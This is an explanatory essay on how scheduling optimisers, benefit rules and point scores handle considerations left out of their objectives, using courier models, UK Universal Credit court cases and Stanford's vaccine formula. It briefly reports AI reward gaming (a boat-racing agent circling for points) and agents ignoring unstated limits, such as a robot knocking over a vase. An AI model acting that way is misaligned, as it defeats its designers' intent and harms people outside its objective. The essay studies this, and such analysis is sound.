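# How rule-based and optimising systems handle considerations left out of their objectives

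## What it means for a consideration to be left out

An omitted consideration is something that matters to the designers of a decision-making system, or to the people it affects, but is not included in any of the system's rules, weights, constraints or objectives. For example, software that assigns delivery shifts may have no measure of how tired couriers are, so it assigns shifts as if they never got tired. This can happen without anyone deciding that tiredness is unimportant and without the software malfunctioning.

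The problem is older than computers, since any written rule covers only what its author put into it. Economists had a theory of contracts with gaps well before programmers needed a theory of the same problem.

### The parts of a system, on one case

Every few minutes, a delivery platform has to decide which couriers to keep on shift and which orders to give them. *Enhancing Courier Scheduling in Crowdsourced Last-Mile Delivery through Dynamic Shift Extensions* (Saleh, Al Hanbali and Baubaid, 2024) presents a model of this decision that is small enough to examine piece by piece. The model includes committed couriers, who book shifts with a fixed start and end, and occasional couriers, who log in when they like.

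The software's inputs are the facts it receives. Here they include each order's pickup point, destination and latest time for assignment, every courier's location, and the hours of every booked shift.

A rule-based system would act on those inputs by applying conditions and consequences that people wrote, without searching for a best outcome. For example, a rule might offer a courier an extension if their shift ends in six minutes and orders are waiting. Saleh and colleagues built an optimiser, a system that searches among possible actions for the one that scores best on its objective. The objective is the quantity the system tries to maximise or minimise, in this case the platform's profit over the day. Each round of decisions adds the revenue from assigned orders and subtracts six costs: committed couriers' wages and distance pay, occasional couriers' flat fees and distance pay, a penalty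 for every lost order, and the extra pay for extended shifts. The system searches by trial and error in simulation, but people wrote the objective by hand.

A weight is the number that sets how much one input counts in a score or objective. Two weights together set a trade-off rate, which is how much of one good the system will give up for one more unit of another. In the experiments, an order brings in 60 monetary units and a committed courier's travel costs 0.1 per unit of distance, so on those two numbers alone, one order is worth 600 units of courier travel.

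A constraint is a limit that a solution must respect, whatever the effect on the objective. The model has three constraints, which cap the number of extension offers per round, allow each courier at most one order in a round, and allow each order at most one courier. Designers choose whether to treat something as a constraint or a weight, though sometimes the problem forces their choice. artint.info's *Optimization*, part of an online textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the example of exams at the University of British Columbia, where 30,000 students and 1,700 course sections had to fit into 52 time slots. No timetable satisfied the obvious constraint that no student should sit two exams at once, so the schedulers capped the number of clashes per section and penalised the rest.

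The courier model doesn't include rest, and neither its objective nor its constraints refer to the hours a courier has already worked. A courier can decline an extension, but the model treats the answer as random, with a probability that is specific to the courier and does not change with the length of the day. Tiredness could affect the software only by leading a courier to refuse. This is fairly ordinary for the field. According to the review *Emerging Optimization Problems for Distribution in Same-day Delivery* (2024), meal-delivery models usually measure delivery time, the number of orders delivered and the cost per order, so they treat the courier mainly as a cost.

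### Four ways to go missing

Sometimes a consideration is left out because nobody thought of it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) opens by retelling an example from OpenAI, which trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it with the game's own points. The boat went round in circles hitting the targets that gave points and never finished the race. The designers wanted it to finish, but it had not occurred to them that it could score highly without doing so.

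Other considerations are familiar to everyone involved but are left out because nobody has a usable measure of them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of software that picks posts for a feed. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to count, but well-being is extremely hard to measure and is left out of the objective. Courier tiredness looks like a similar case, though it is easy to mistake not trying to measure something for being unable to. The platform already holds the start time of every booked shift, which is a crude measure of tiredness but better than none.

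A system can also have data on a consideration but give it no weight in its objective. In Saleh and colleagues' model, the platform has the location of every logged-in occasional courier, but it pays them only for the distance from the restaurant to the customer, not for the ride to the restaurant. Suppose one occasional courier is 1 unit of distance from the restaurant and another is 10 units away. If both were committed couriers, sending the farther one would cost the platform 0.9 monetary units more, and the objective would include that difference. Because they are occasional couriers, the two assignments score the same. If the farther courier gets the order, that courier rides the nine extra units unpaid.

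Finally, designers leave some things out on purpose. *Pricing, bundling, and driver behavior in crowdsourced delivery* (2025) presents an optimiser that decides which deliveries to bundle, which drivers to offer them to and how much to pay, using estimates of how likely each driver is to accept. Its conclusion lists the disadvantages drivers may face, and fairness in who gets which offers, as topics for future research, so the researchers knew of these issues and left them out of the model. Deliberate exclusion can also be benign. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention "adversarial blinding", in which engineers hide from a learning system which setting its data came from, so that what it learns will carry over to a new setting.

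A system's output does not show why a consideration was left out. The designers of a courier platform may have overlooked the ride to the pickup, failed to measure it, given it no weight or removed it. Four platforms that differ only in which of these happened, and otherwise run identical code, will send the same couriers to the same restaurants, because the assignments depend on the inputs, the constraints and the objective, not on the reason a term is missing. An outsider who could rerun the software with one courier moved across town would discover that the ride makes no difference to the result, but not why it was left out.

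It may not even be possible to tell from a system's output whether a consideration is missing from its objective. In *Marginal-Cost Clustering for Courier Dispatch*, Park, Cibaku and Das (2026) minimise travel time, plus a penalty for reaching a stop before or after its promised window, plus a fixed charge for each courier used. They penalise earliness and lateness at the same rate, so arriving early at one stop to reduce lateness further down the route gains nothing. They therefore have couriers wait for the window to open, which makes earliness zero at every stop, and they call the earliness term "inert". Removing the term but keeping the waiting rule would produce the same routes, so nobody could tell from the routes that the objective penalised earliness. Evidence about what is missing, and why, has to come from the specification, the design notes or the people who wrote them.

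### Why nobody writes the complete version

To leave nothing out, a designer would need what economists call a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the reward for every action in every state of the world. Such a contract would match a hired agent's interests perfectly to the employer's, but nobody writes one. According to Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, real contracts are badly worded and "leave out important things".

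Hart, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for this work, gives the example of a power plant that settles next to a coal mine and signs a long supply contract. The plant needs pure coal, but coal has many possible impurities, and the parties cannot say in advance which will matter. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the one that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to produce but more expensive to burn, and because the contract does not mention ash, the mine may be within its rights to deliver it. Hart and Sanford Grossman concluded that the important question about an incomplete contract is who has the right to decide on matters it leaves out. Their answer was the owner of the asset, here the mine.

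Adding more terms to an objective does not reliably help either, because people can add only the terms they can measure. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) gives the example of a teacher who is paid according to pupils' test scores and may then spend too little time on creativity and independent thinking. A flat salary can produce a better balance of the teacher's time.

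Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied this to AI. They argue that the reward function, the objective that designers give to a learning system, has gaps for much the same reasons that a contract does. People cannot foresee every circumstance, and foreseeing and drafting take effort, so designers stop when more effort no longer seems worthwhile. Just as parties to a contract omit what a court could not verify, engineers omit what no known technique can get a machine to learn. Both sometimes leave a gap knowingly, either for strategic reasons or because they plan to revise once they have more information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the same reasoning to large language models and calls complete contracts "practically infeasible" for AI systems.

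The argument is convincing as an explanation of why no designer can write down everything that matters to couriers, but much weaker as an explanation of why any single item is left out. Including the ride to the pickup, for example, would take one more term in a formula that already has seven. The economists' reasons do not fit that omission very well. The platform can observe the ride and could easily price it, but the ride happens to cost the platform nothing.

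### What fills the gap for people

People routinely manage with incomplete contracts, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main contribution is to explain how. They use an example from earlier work on AI safety, in which designers reward a robot for carrying boxes across a room and train it with nothing in the way. When a vase later stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward function doesn't include vases. A person paid per box under a contract that also doesn't mention vases would walk around the vase.

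An employment contract includes more than its written terms. The worker reads in an implied term that breaking things has consequences, because her employer may deduct the damage from her pay or fire her, word may get round, and she may feel ashamed. Courts enforce the formal penalties, while custom and culture support the rest. The law similarly reads unstated terms into instructions given to people who act for others. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of someone told to send a document by overnight mail. The instruction does not name a carrier, so the law gives the agent implied authority to make a reasonable choice. If the limit was $100 and the agent spends $150, the agent may owe the other $50, a penalty that a software agent does not face.

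A program has no such supplement unless somebody builds one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that giving it a fixed list of values would repeat the original problem, because the right answer about the vase changes if the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, and changes again if the vase is sacred. They want a machine that can predict how a given community would judge an act and count the expected disapproval against it.

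In 2018 that was a research programme, and language models have since made part of it possible. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, took signed contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and asked people and language models to predict it from the remaining text. Lay readers were right about half the time, practising lawyers 59% of the time and language models 88%. The models were nearly always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60% of the time when it was unusual. This is a strong result, though a negotiated contract contains far more relevant information than a seven-term profit formula, and it records the wishes of both sides.

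Acting on an unstated requirement in the middle of a task seems to be harder than naming one. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested models on requests such as deleting old documents to free up space, which any colleague would take to exclude active projects and files without a backup. The best model met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios. The test included only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, and newer models have since replaced all of those leading models. More recent tests still show a gap. In *NormGym*, published in November 2026, agents had to finish a task while working out and obeying the unfamiliar norms of those around them. Claude Opus 5 managed both in 55.3% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. The best human attempts, collected to show that the scenarios were solvable rather than to measure average human performance, reached 88.0%.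 *AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents complied less well when constraints were unclear and seldom asked about them, and it advises users not to rely on an agent to infer limits from the goal.

Researchers are also trying to build the supplement from law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes using legal rules as a source of content, legal methods of interpretation to guide a system's reasoning, and legal concepts such as fiduciary duty as a structure. None of this applies to the two courier models above, because neither contains a language model or any component that could learn a custom from its surroundings.

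Much working software runs with some considerations left out. A rule then falls back on some default, while an optimiser may do worse than overlook the missing consideration, if the computer scientist Stuart Russell is right that it will often push unconstrained variables to extremes. The people who bear the result often had no hand in writing the objective, such as the riders in the Deliveroo case, in which an Italian court examined how a platform's ranking treated missed shifts. A courier who rides across town unpaid loses the same time whether the cause is an omission, somebody's intention, or behaviour that a model picked up in training.

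## How rules and point scores treat facts they have no place for

A program that applies rules has to return an answer even when it lacks a fact that would change the answer. Benefits software, for instance, must pay each claimant some amount every month, even if it has no record of their wages. The programmers of such systems therefore have to choose what the program will assume when a record is missing, and they sometimes choose without noticing. Point scores, which multiply each input by a weight and add the results, need the same choice for every empty field.

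### When no record means no

Systems usually treat whatever is not on record as false. Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, called this the closed-world assumption. In *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977), he gave the example of an airline's database, which lists every flight and the cities it connects. If the database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, a program using the assumption infers that the flight does not connect those cities, although nobody entered that fact.

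Another of Reiter's examples is a school with four teachers, a, b, c and d, and three students, A, B and C, which makes twelve possible pairings. The database records four: a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. If someone asks who does not teach B, the answer under ordinary logic contains no names, because nothing in the database proves that c or d does not teach B. Reiter called this stricter reading the open-world assumption. Under the closed-world assumption, the program treats any pairing it cannot prove from the database as false. This adds eight negative facts to the four positive ones, and the answer becomes c and d.

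The method saves a lot of work, since in most subjects the negative facts far outnumber the positive ones. But the people who fill the database have to know everything relevant, because the method, in Reiter's words, "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". If the school did not know whether a teaches C, it could not leave that entry blank, because the database would treat the blank as a no.

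Reiter thought that most applications warranted the assumption that any fact not recorded is false. It holds for an airline's list of flights, which is complete by definition because the airline decides which flights exist. But records about people can be incomplete. Weeks can pass before anyone tells the system that a courier is ill or a tenant has had a baby, and until then the program will treat the courier as healthy and the tenant as childless.

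The assumption can also make a program contradict itself. Suppose a hospital's database records that a trainee doctor is working on ward 1 or ward 2 this month, but not which. The program cannot prove that she is on ward 1, so it assumes she is not. It assumes the same about ward 2 for the same reason, and the two assumptions together contradict the record. Reiter showed that this cannot happen in a consistent database made up of Horn clauses, a type of logical statement that cannot be used to record that one of several things is true without specifying which. That guarantees only that the program's answers agree with each other. If the hospital deletes the record, the contradiction goes away, but the program still assumes the trainee is on neither ward.

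A default value is the figure a program uses when it has received none. Zero is a common choice, but a programmer could also use last month's figure or the average, or have the program stop and prompt for the figure. Each choice produces errors about different people. If a wage report goes missing, a default of zero makes a person in work appear to earn nothing, while a default of last month's wage makes someone who has just lost a job appear employed.

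### Exceptions that nobody can list

A rule can also go wrong when every fact it requires is on record, because its author did not think of a condition that matters. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, ran into this problem when he tried to express common sense in logic. His paper *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* considers the rule that if things get into a boat at the shore, the boat travels to another point and they get out, then they are at that point. The rule fails if the boat has a leak or no oars, or, in McCarthy's own example, if it is a diesel boat and a cow turd dropped by a passing hawk hits its exhaust stack. One can add these conditions to the rule, but a critic can always think of another.

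Nobody can list every exception to a rule, because the exceptions have no end. McCarthy called this the qualification problem. Even if a long list existed, a program that had to check all of it before each river crossing would rarely get across. In *Circumscription*, McCarthy proposed a way round the problem. A programmer writes that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and the program assumes that the only things preventing it are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. If those facts do not imply a leak, the program concludes that the boat can cross.

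Under McCarthy's method, adding a fact can cancel an earlier conclusion, which cannot happen in ordinary logic. For example, the program stops inferring that the boat is usable once its premises include a leak.

The method lets a program act without a complete list of exceptions, but it does not supply the missing ones. McCarthy said that the conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has considered all the relevant facts. He also distinguished puzzles from real life. By convention, a puzzle contains only what its text mentions or implies, so someone who answers a river-crossing puzzle by walking to a bridge half a mile upstream has missed the point. On a real riverbank, a person can only guess that there is no bridge. Administrative software mostly treats real people's cases like puzzles, as if the recorded facts were the only ones.

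Lawyers have a similar account of why rules fail. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, observes that every rule is a generalisation made to serve a purpose. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. It is over-inclusive (it covers cases it should not) because it bars some responsible fifteen-year-olds, and under-inclusive (it misses cases it should cover) because it does not bar reckless adults. Similarly, a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign excludes a well-behaved guide dog and, read literally, admits a bear. Schauer adds that even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly may have bad results in circumstances that its writers had not imagined.

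When a rule fits a case badly, people can treat it as a rule of thumb and follow its purpose, letting the guide dog in, or they can treat its wording as a reason in itself and follow it even where it defeats the purpose. Schauer argues that a rule exists only to the extent that people do the latter. He does not regard this as a defect, because it is how rules distribute power. For example, a police officer who may ticket drivers for exceeding 55 miles per hour has to find out how fast a car was going, but has no authority to decide what speed is unlawful or when to excuse it.

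Software that applies rules is an extreme case of following the wording. A waiter who turns away a guide dog knows what the sign is for and could change his mind. A program has no access to a rule's purpose unless someone has written it in, which is why Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's robot knocked over the vase.

Schauer also asks how strongly judges should presume that legislatures have excluded whatever they did not include, a question very close to Reiter's. Lawyers have a maxim that mentioning one thing excludes others, and a judge who applies it strictly is making a closed-world assumption about the statute. A judge can decide in each case how far to take that assumption, while a programmer usually settles it once for every case the software will handle.

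### Two wages in one month

The United Kingdom's government automated such rules for millions of people in Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people on low incomes. The details come from the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), a case brought by four single mothers.

Danielle Johnson was a school dinner lady. Her employer spread her pay evenly over the year, at £472 a month, and paid it on the last working day of each month. She claimed Universal Credit on 31 August 2017, the day before she started the job. The claim date determines a claimant's "assessment period", the month over which the system adds up income. Hers ran from the last day of each month to the second-last day of the next.

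Three regulations then determined what she got. Regulation 54 bases earned income on "the actual amounts received in that period", so pay counts by the date it arrives, not the month in which the person earned it. Regulation 61 covers the source of the figures. Most employers report each wage payment to the tax authority, HMRC, which passes the report to the Department for Work and Pensions. If no report arrives during an assessment period, the law's default is to treat earnings from that job as nil. Regulation 22 reduces the benefit as earnings rise. A parent may keep a fixed amount, the work allowance, and the department deducts 63% of whatever she earned above it.

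If M is the maximum award, E the earnings counted in the period and A the allowance, then

award = M − 0.63 × (E − A),

with no deduction when E is below A.

The problem arose when the last day of a month fell on a Saturday, Sunday or bank holiday, because the employer then paid early. In 2018, for example, a claimant with Johnson's assessment period who was paid at the end of the month received wages on Thursday 31 May and Friday 29 June, both within the period from 31 May to 29 June. The next period, from 30 June to 30 July, contained no payday. The software therefore calculated the first award as if the claimant's earnings had doubled and the second as if the claimant had earned nothing, although the claimant's work had not changed.

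The judgment gives enough figures to calculate the effect: monthly pay of £472, a maximum award of about £950 and an allowance of £292.

| Assessment period | Wages counted | Amount above allowance | Deduction (63%) | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wage | £472 | £180 | £113.40 | £836.60 |
| Two wages | £944 | £652 | £410.76 | £539.24 |
| No wage | £0 | £0 | £0 | £950.00 |

Two normal months bring in £1,673.20 of benefit. A double month followed by an empty one brings in £1,489.24, which is £183.96 less for the same work and pay. The difference is 63% of one allowance. Johnson could set only one allowance against the two wages in the double month, and the other lapsed in the empty month because she had no wage. For a wage E and an allowance A, the deductions are 0.63 × (2E − 2A) over two normal months and 0.63 × (2E − A) in a double month. The loss is therefore 0.63 × A whatever the wage,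 as long as the wage is at least as large as the allowance.

The pay and the maximum award in these figures date from around 2018, when the allowance was £192, but the £292 allowance applied only from April 2020. With the 2018 allowance, the awards come to £773.60 in a normal month, £476.24 in a double month and £950 in an empty one, and each lost allowance costs £120.96. These awards are close to those in Johnson's own records, in which she received about £750, about £480 and over £900. A claimant with her dates had four empty periods in 2018, and so would have lost £483.84 over the year. Johnson told the court she was losing about £500.

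The calculation had no place for the month to which a wage belonged. The employers had reported real payments on time, and there was no payment in the empty months. Regulation 61 lets officials set aside a report that is missing or wrong, but the court held that this did not help the four women, because their reports were accurate.

The swings did damage beyond the lost allowances. Because the department pays Universal Credit after the end of each period, the low award arrived the month after the double pay, when those wages had often been spent. Claire Woods, another of the four, received over £1,000 after periods with no wages but only £64 after one with two. She turned down a promotion, partly because two of the higher wages in one period would have ended her award for that month. Later she put off becoming an occupational therapist because the experience she needed was in the National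 Health Service, which paid on the last working day of the month. She worked at a livestock auction and in a café instead. Her sister, whose assessment period began on the 15th, did not have the problem. Katie Stewart asked prospective employers when they paid before she applied.

HMRC, the tax authority, already had a partial remedy. Its guidance told employers who paid early because of a weekend or holiday to report the usual payday instead of the actual one. If the women's employers had done this, the problem would have disappeared for anyone whose contract set payday as the last day of the month, though perhaps not for those whose contracts set it as the last working day. One of the department's witnesses seems to have assumed that employers did report this way.

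### Automation as a defence

The government accepted that the effect on the four women was arbitrary and that no policy required it. It argued that a system for millions of people needs simple inputs and clear lines, and that some people will always fall on the wrong side of them. A computer could add up the payments received in a month, but it could not judge which month each payment was for. Officials put the cost of building the system at £1.3 billion by September 2018, with about another £1 billion to come. They said that an automated fix would require rebuilding the part that calculates awards, which would cost at least £7.35 million, and that an official would need about an hour and a half to correct a case by hand. The court heard that the problem might affect 85,000 claimants. Correcting each claimant's case once would take about 127,500 hours, so the objection to manual correction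 was serious.

The High Court had found for the women in 2019 by reading the rule flexibly. Under regulation 54, income must be "based on" the amounts received, and the judges took this to allow an adjustment where a payment plainly belonged to another period. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading in June 2020. Lady Justice Rose pointed out that regulation 54 also covers tradesmen who receive lump sums and salespeople who receive bonuses for six months' work. If officials had to decide which period each of those payments belonged to, they could no longer automate the calculation, and automation was one of the scheme's aims. The court permitted only the adjustments that the regulations listed, in effect making a closed-world assumption about exceptions.

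The women won anyway, because the court held that the minister had acted irrationally by not adding the missing exception. Rose acknowledged that the threshold for finding irrationality is very high. She relied on how many people the problem affected, how long it lasted, how arbitrary it was and how directly it conflicted with the scheme's aim of rewarding work. Some of the women had told the court that their finances would be steadier if they stopped working.

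Rose also doubted that the software could not handle such cases. The department had amended the regulations many times "without fatally upsetting the computer", and had made exceptions for compensation paid to victims of the 2017 Manchester bombing and others. Paydays and bank holidays are predictable years ahead, so she thought a program could recognise a claimant whose payday coincided with the end of her assessment period, detect two roughly equal payments, and move the second into the next period. Official papers from 2012 supported her view. When a minister worried that claimants might manipulate the timing of bonuses, officials replied that they were working on thresholds to flag unusual changes in earnings for investigation, but they never built these into the scheme.

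Nothing in those papers shows that anyone had told the minister about early paydays. The gap probably began as an oversight, but the department knew of it by 2018. Whether refusing to fix a known gap amounts to intending its effects is a separate question.

The government then changed the rule. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020) states that the purpose was to move a monthly wage into a different assessment period where necessary to keep a regular payment cycle, so that only one set of earnings would count in each period. The Child Poverty Action Group, a charity that represented three of the four women, reports in *Universal credit, earned income and monthly pay* that the amendment took effect on 16 November 2020 and applies only to people on regular monthly pay. Officials made the adjustment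 by hand at first, and by August 2021 the system made it automatically. Within about fourteen months of the judgment, the department had automated a correction that its witness had described as impossible without rebuilding the calculator. This shows that Rose was right about what the software could do, though it does not show what the work cost.

### Thirteen paydays in twelve months

The amendment did not cover people paid every four weeks. Sharon Pantellerisco, a home carer and single mother, worked sixteen hours a week at the minimum wage for her age, then £8.21 an hour. Her case concerned the benefit cap, which limits the total benefits a household can receive. The cap does not apply to a claimant whose earnings in an assessment period are at least equal to sixteen hours' pay a week at that wage.

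The regulations calculate the monthly threshold by multiplying the weekly figure by 52 and dividing by 12, which gave £569.23 in 2019–20. Pantellerisco worked the required sixteen hours every week, but her employer paid her £525.44 every four weeks, so in eleven of the year's twelve assessment periods she fell £43.79 short and the cap applied. A year contains thirteen four-week pay periods, so the remaining assessment period included two paydays and she cleared the threshold. Over the year she earned £6,830.72, which is twelve times the monthly threshold.

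The High Court's *Pantellerisco v SSWP* (2020) records that the claimant received £1,398.87 for one period in July and August 2019. She would have received £1,862.10 had the department counted a twelfth of her annual income. A department official told the court that Universal Credit was not designed to collect hours of work and used earnings instead, partly because the wage reports allowed an automatic calculation. The official also saw an advantage in this, since people with higher hourly pay could escape the cap by working fewer hours. In Schauer's terms, the test is under-inclusive for carers on four-weekly pay, and the department was content with it.

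Pantellerisco won in the High Court in July 2020, a month after the *Johnson* ruling. CPAG's *Universal credit, benefit cap and those paid 4 weekly* reports that the Court of Appeal found for the government on 8 October 2021, and that the Supreme Court refused permission for a further appeal in August 2022. The Court of Appeal held that the High Court judge had been wrong simply to apply *Johnson*. In its view, helping people on four-weekly pay would mean giving up the principle of counting what a claimant actually receives in the period, which would seriously impair the "workability and reliability" of assessing what claimants were due. The court therefore held that it was not irrational to leave the rule unchanged.

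A monthly wage paid early can be moved back to the period it belongs to, which restores the pattern of one wage per period. Thirteen payments cannot be assigned one to a month, so a remedy would have to average them. The calculation is simple. Multiplying £525.44 by 13 and dividing by 12 gives £569.23, and the regulations already use a conversion of this kind to set the threshold. Identifying how often an employer pays someone is harder. The government said in *Johnson* that it had no predictable way to do this and would have to rely on claimants to report it.

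Later claimants have lost because of the Court of Appeal's ruling. In *Secretary of State for Work & Pensions v SM*, which the Upper Tribunal decided in April 2025, a care-home worker normally worked sixteen hours a week at £9 an hour, an average of £624 a month. That was above the May 2020 threshold of £604.59, but her only wage in the assessment period was £594 for four weeks, so the department deducted £318 under the cap. A lower tribunal had found in her favour by following the High Court's decision in *Pantellerisco*. The Upper Tribunal judge held that her case could not succeed because the Court of Appeal had overturned that decision.

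### What a point score does with a fact it lacks

The rules in these cases turn on thresholds and dates. Many organisations instead rank people by a point score, which has the form

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is an input, such as a person's age, and each w is its weight. If a fact is not among the inputs, it adds nothing. Two people with identical inputs get the same score, however different they are in every other respect.

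It does not follow that the score is unrelated to the missing fact. People who differ in that fact usually differ in some of the inputs too, and the inputs carry the difference into the score. Call the missing fact z. For each input, take its slope on z, which is how much the input tends to rise or fall when z is one unit higher. Multiply each slope by the weight of its input and add up the results:

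slope of S on z = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ,

where b₁ is the slope of the first input on z, and so on. With the usual straight-line fit this is exact, because the score is just a weighted sum of the inputs. One can think of the total as the indirect weight of the missing fact. Nobody chose it, and nobody can work it out from the formula alone, because the slopes depend on the people the organisation is scoring.

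Suppose a hospital ranks its staff for a vaccine with two inputs. Each year of age earns 0.02 points, and each percentage point of infection among the staff of a person's unit earns 0.5 points. The score omits how many shifts a person works with infected patients. Suppose also that, across the staff, each extra shift of this kind per month goes with being two years younger and with a unit infection rate 0.1 percentage points higher. (All of these numbers are invented.) The indirect weight of a shift is then

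0.02 × (−2) + 0.5 × 0.1 = −0.04 + 0.05 = +0.01.

The most exposed staff come out very slightly ahead, because the unit's infection rate just outweighs their youth.

Suppose the same pattern of age and exposure holds among staff who do not belong to any one unit. Their unit field is empty, and the software counts it as zero. Only the age term is left, so the indirect weight of a shift becomes −0.04, and those who spend more time with infected patients tend to rank lower. This tendency appears only in comparisons between people. Giving one person ten more shifts with infected patients would not change their score, so a test that alters a single record and reruns the program would miss it.

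Scoring a missing unit as zero also puts people at a disadvantage, because zero is the score of a unit where nobody has been infected. The software therefore treats them as if they worked in the safest unit in the hospital. If the average unit has an infection rate of 2%, a person with an empty field gets a full point less than the average colleague, which is as much as 50 years of age would earn. The designers could avoid this by measuring each unit's rate relative to the hospital average, so that zero stood for an average unit. The gap between any two people who have a unit would stay the same, but everyone without one would gain a point relative to the rest.

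Something similar happened in December 2020, when Stanford's hospitals in California used a point score to decide which employees would get the first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. Only 7 of the roughly 1,300 residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) were selected, though many residents were treating COVID patients in person.

MIT Technology Review published the formula a few days later. It combined a person's age with figures for their job and department, including how common COVID was among the people working there, and with guidance from California's health department. In an email reported by ProPublica, which broke the story, a chief resident told colleagues that residents had no assigned location to enter into the calculation because they rotate between departments, and that being young pushed them further down.

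The hospital knew that every resident was working somewhere, but had no single location on file for each of them. This is close to Reiter's problem of the trainee on ward 1 or ward 2, and the outcome was the same: residents got no location points. They also scored lower on age because they were young. Both effects could have happened without anyone placing a low value on residents, and anyone who checked the finished list by job title would have seen the result at once. After residents protested, Stanford apologised and revised its plan.

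## Why an optimiser uses up what its objective does not count

The Stanford vaccine formula only scored staff and could not change how much time they spent with infected patients. An optimiser chooses actions, so it can raise its score by changing things that the score leaves out. For instance, a scheduling program that counts only deliveries can, without being instructed to, cut the couriers' rest to get more deliveries.

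Stuart Russell described the general pattern in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment on the website Edge.org. If a system can set n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, where k is smaller than n, he wrote that it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

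Russell was writing about the risks of very capable AI. Just before the remark, according to AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, he says that human values are very hard to pin down and that a capable system will try to acquire resources to complete its task. The mechanism does not require advanced AI, and a single courier's shift can illustrate it.

### Sixty deliveries and no rest

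A courier works a shift of 480 minutes. Each delivery takes 8 minutes, and any minute without a delivery is rest. With r minutes of rest, the number of deliveries is

d = (480 − r) / 8 = 60 − r/8.

The objective counts only one of the two variables, deliveries, and ignores rest, so the highest-scoring plan is 60 deliveries and no rest. The optimiser cuts rest because resting takes up minutes that deliveries could use, even though the formula doesn't penalise it.

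The shadow price of a limit is how much the best achievable score changes when the limit moves by one unit. Each delivery takes 8 minutes, so an extra minute in the shift would raise the best score by one eighth of a delivery on average, and a required minute of rest would lower it by the same amount. This price follows from the delivery time, and nobody entered it into the program.

Suppose the designers notice the problem and add a term that makes each minute of rest worth w deliveries. The score becomes

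60 − r/8 + wr = 60 + (w − 1/8)r.

The best plan stays the same as before if w is below 0.125, because every minute of rest still lowers the score. Above 0.125, every minute of rest raises the score, so the best plan is to rest all day.

| Value of rest, in deliveries | Best plan | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 deliveries, no rest | 60 |
| 0.12 per minute | 60 deliveries, no rest | 60 |
| 0.13 per minute | No deliveries, 480 minutes of rest | 62.4 |
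| 2 × √(minutes of rest) | 52 deliveries, 64 minutes of rest | 68 |

A designer who tries a weight of 0.12 might well conclude that the new term doesn't work, and one who tries 0.13 might conclude that it has broken the program. The weight at which the answer flips also depends on how long a delivery takes. If better routes cut a delivery to 6 minutes, a minute of rest will displace one sixth of a delivery, about 0.167, and the weight of 0.13 that used to produce a whole day of rest will produce none.

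The flip happens because the formula treats every minute of rest as equally valuable, so if the first minute is worth having, the last one is too. In reality the first half hour probably does a tired courier more good than the tenth. The last row of the table allows for this by making r minutes of rest worth 2√r deliveries. An extra minute is then worth 1/√r, which shrinks as the rest gets longer, and the best plan is the one where it has fallen to the shadow price:

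1/√r = 1/8, so r = 64.

That leaves 416 minutes, enough for 52 deliveries. Errors in the weight also do less damage. If the designers multiply the square root by 1 instead of 2, the courier gets 16 minutes of rest, and if they multiply it by 3, the courier gets 144. Both amounts may be wrong, but in either case the courier still gets some rest and makes some deliveries.

### When the extreme does not happen

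Rest fell to zero because it used the same 480 minutes as deliveries, more rest meant fewer deliveries, and the program could set the amount of rest. Russell qualified his claim with "often", and the exceptions are mostly cases where one of these conditions fails.

If the program only hands out orders and cannot alter the breaks in the rota, the amount of rest does not change. A legal minimum also protects rest, but only up to that minimum.

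Suppose the program does control rest, but only 50 orders come in. They take 400 minutes, so 80 are left over and the shadow price of a minute is zero. The courier might get one break of 80 minutes or ten waits of 8 minutes on the kerb. Both plans score 50, so the choice depends on how the program breaks ties, for example by keeping the first plan it finds. In Saleh and colleagues' model, the two occasional couriers at 1 and 10 units from the restaurant were tied in this way. Even a tiny weight on unbroken breaks, or on the ride to the restaurant, would break such a tie, whereas in the full shift a weight had to exceed one eighth to have any effect.

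An optimiser can also preserve something its objective leaves out when that thing helps meet the objective. Suppose that a courier on a 480-minute shift takes 8 minutes per delivery with a 32-minute break and 9 minutes without one. The courier completes 53 deliveries without the break. Taking it leaves 448 minutes, enough for 56. The program will therefore schedule the break even though its objective has no term for rest. It will not schedule a 33rd minute, because that would reduce the total to 55.

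### Armstrong's objection

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objected that Russell's conclusion is not immediately obvious. He argued that maximising a quantity will probably push other things to extremes, because very high values of anything tend to require unusual circumstances. But an objective might specify only an ordinary value.

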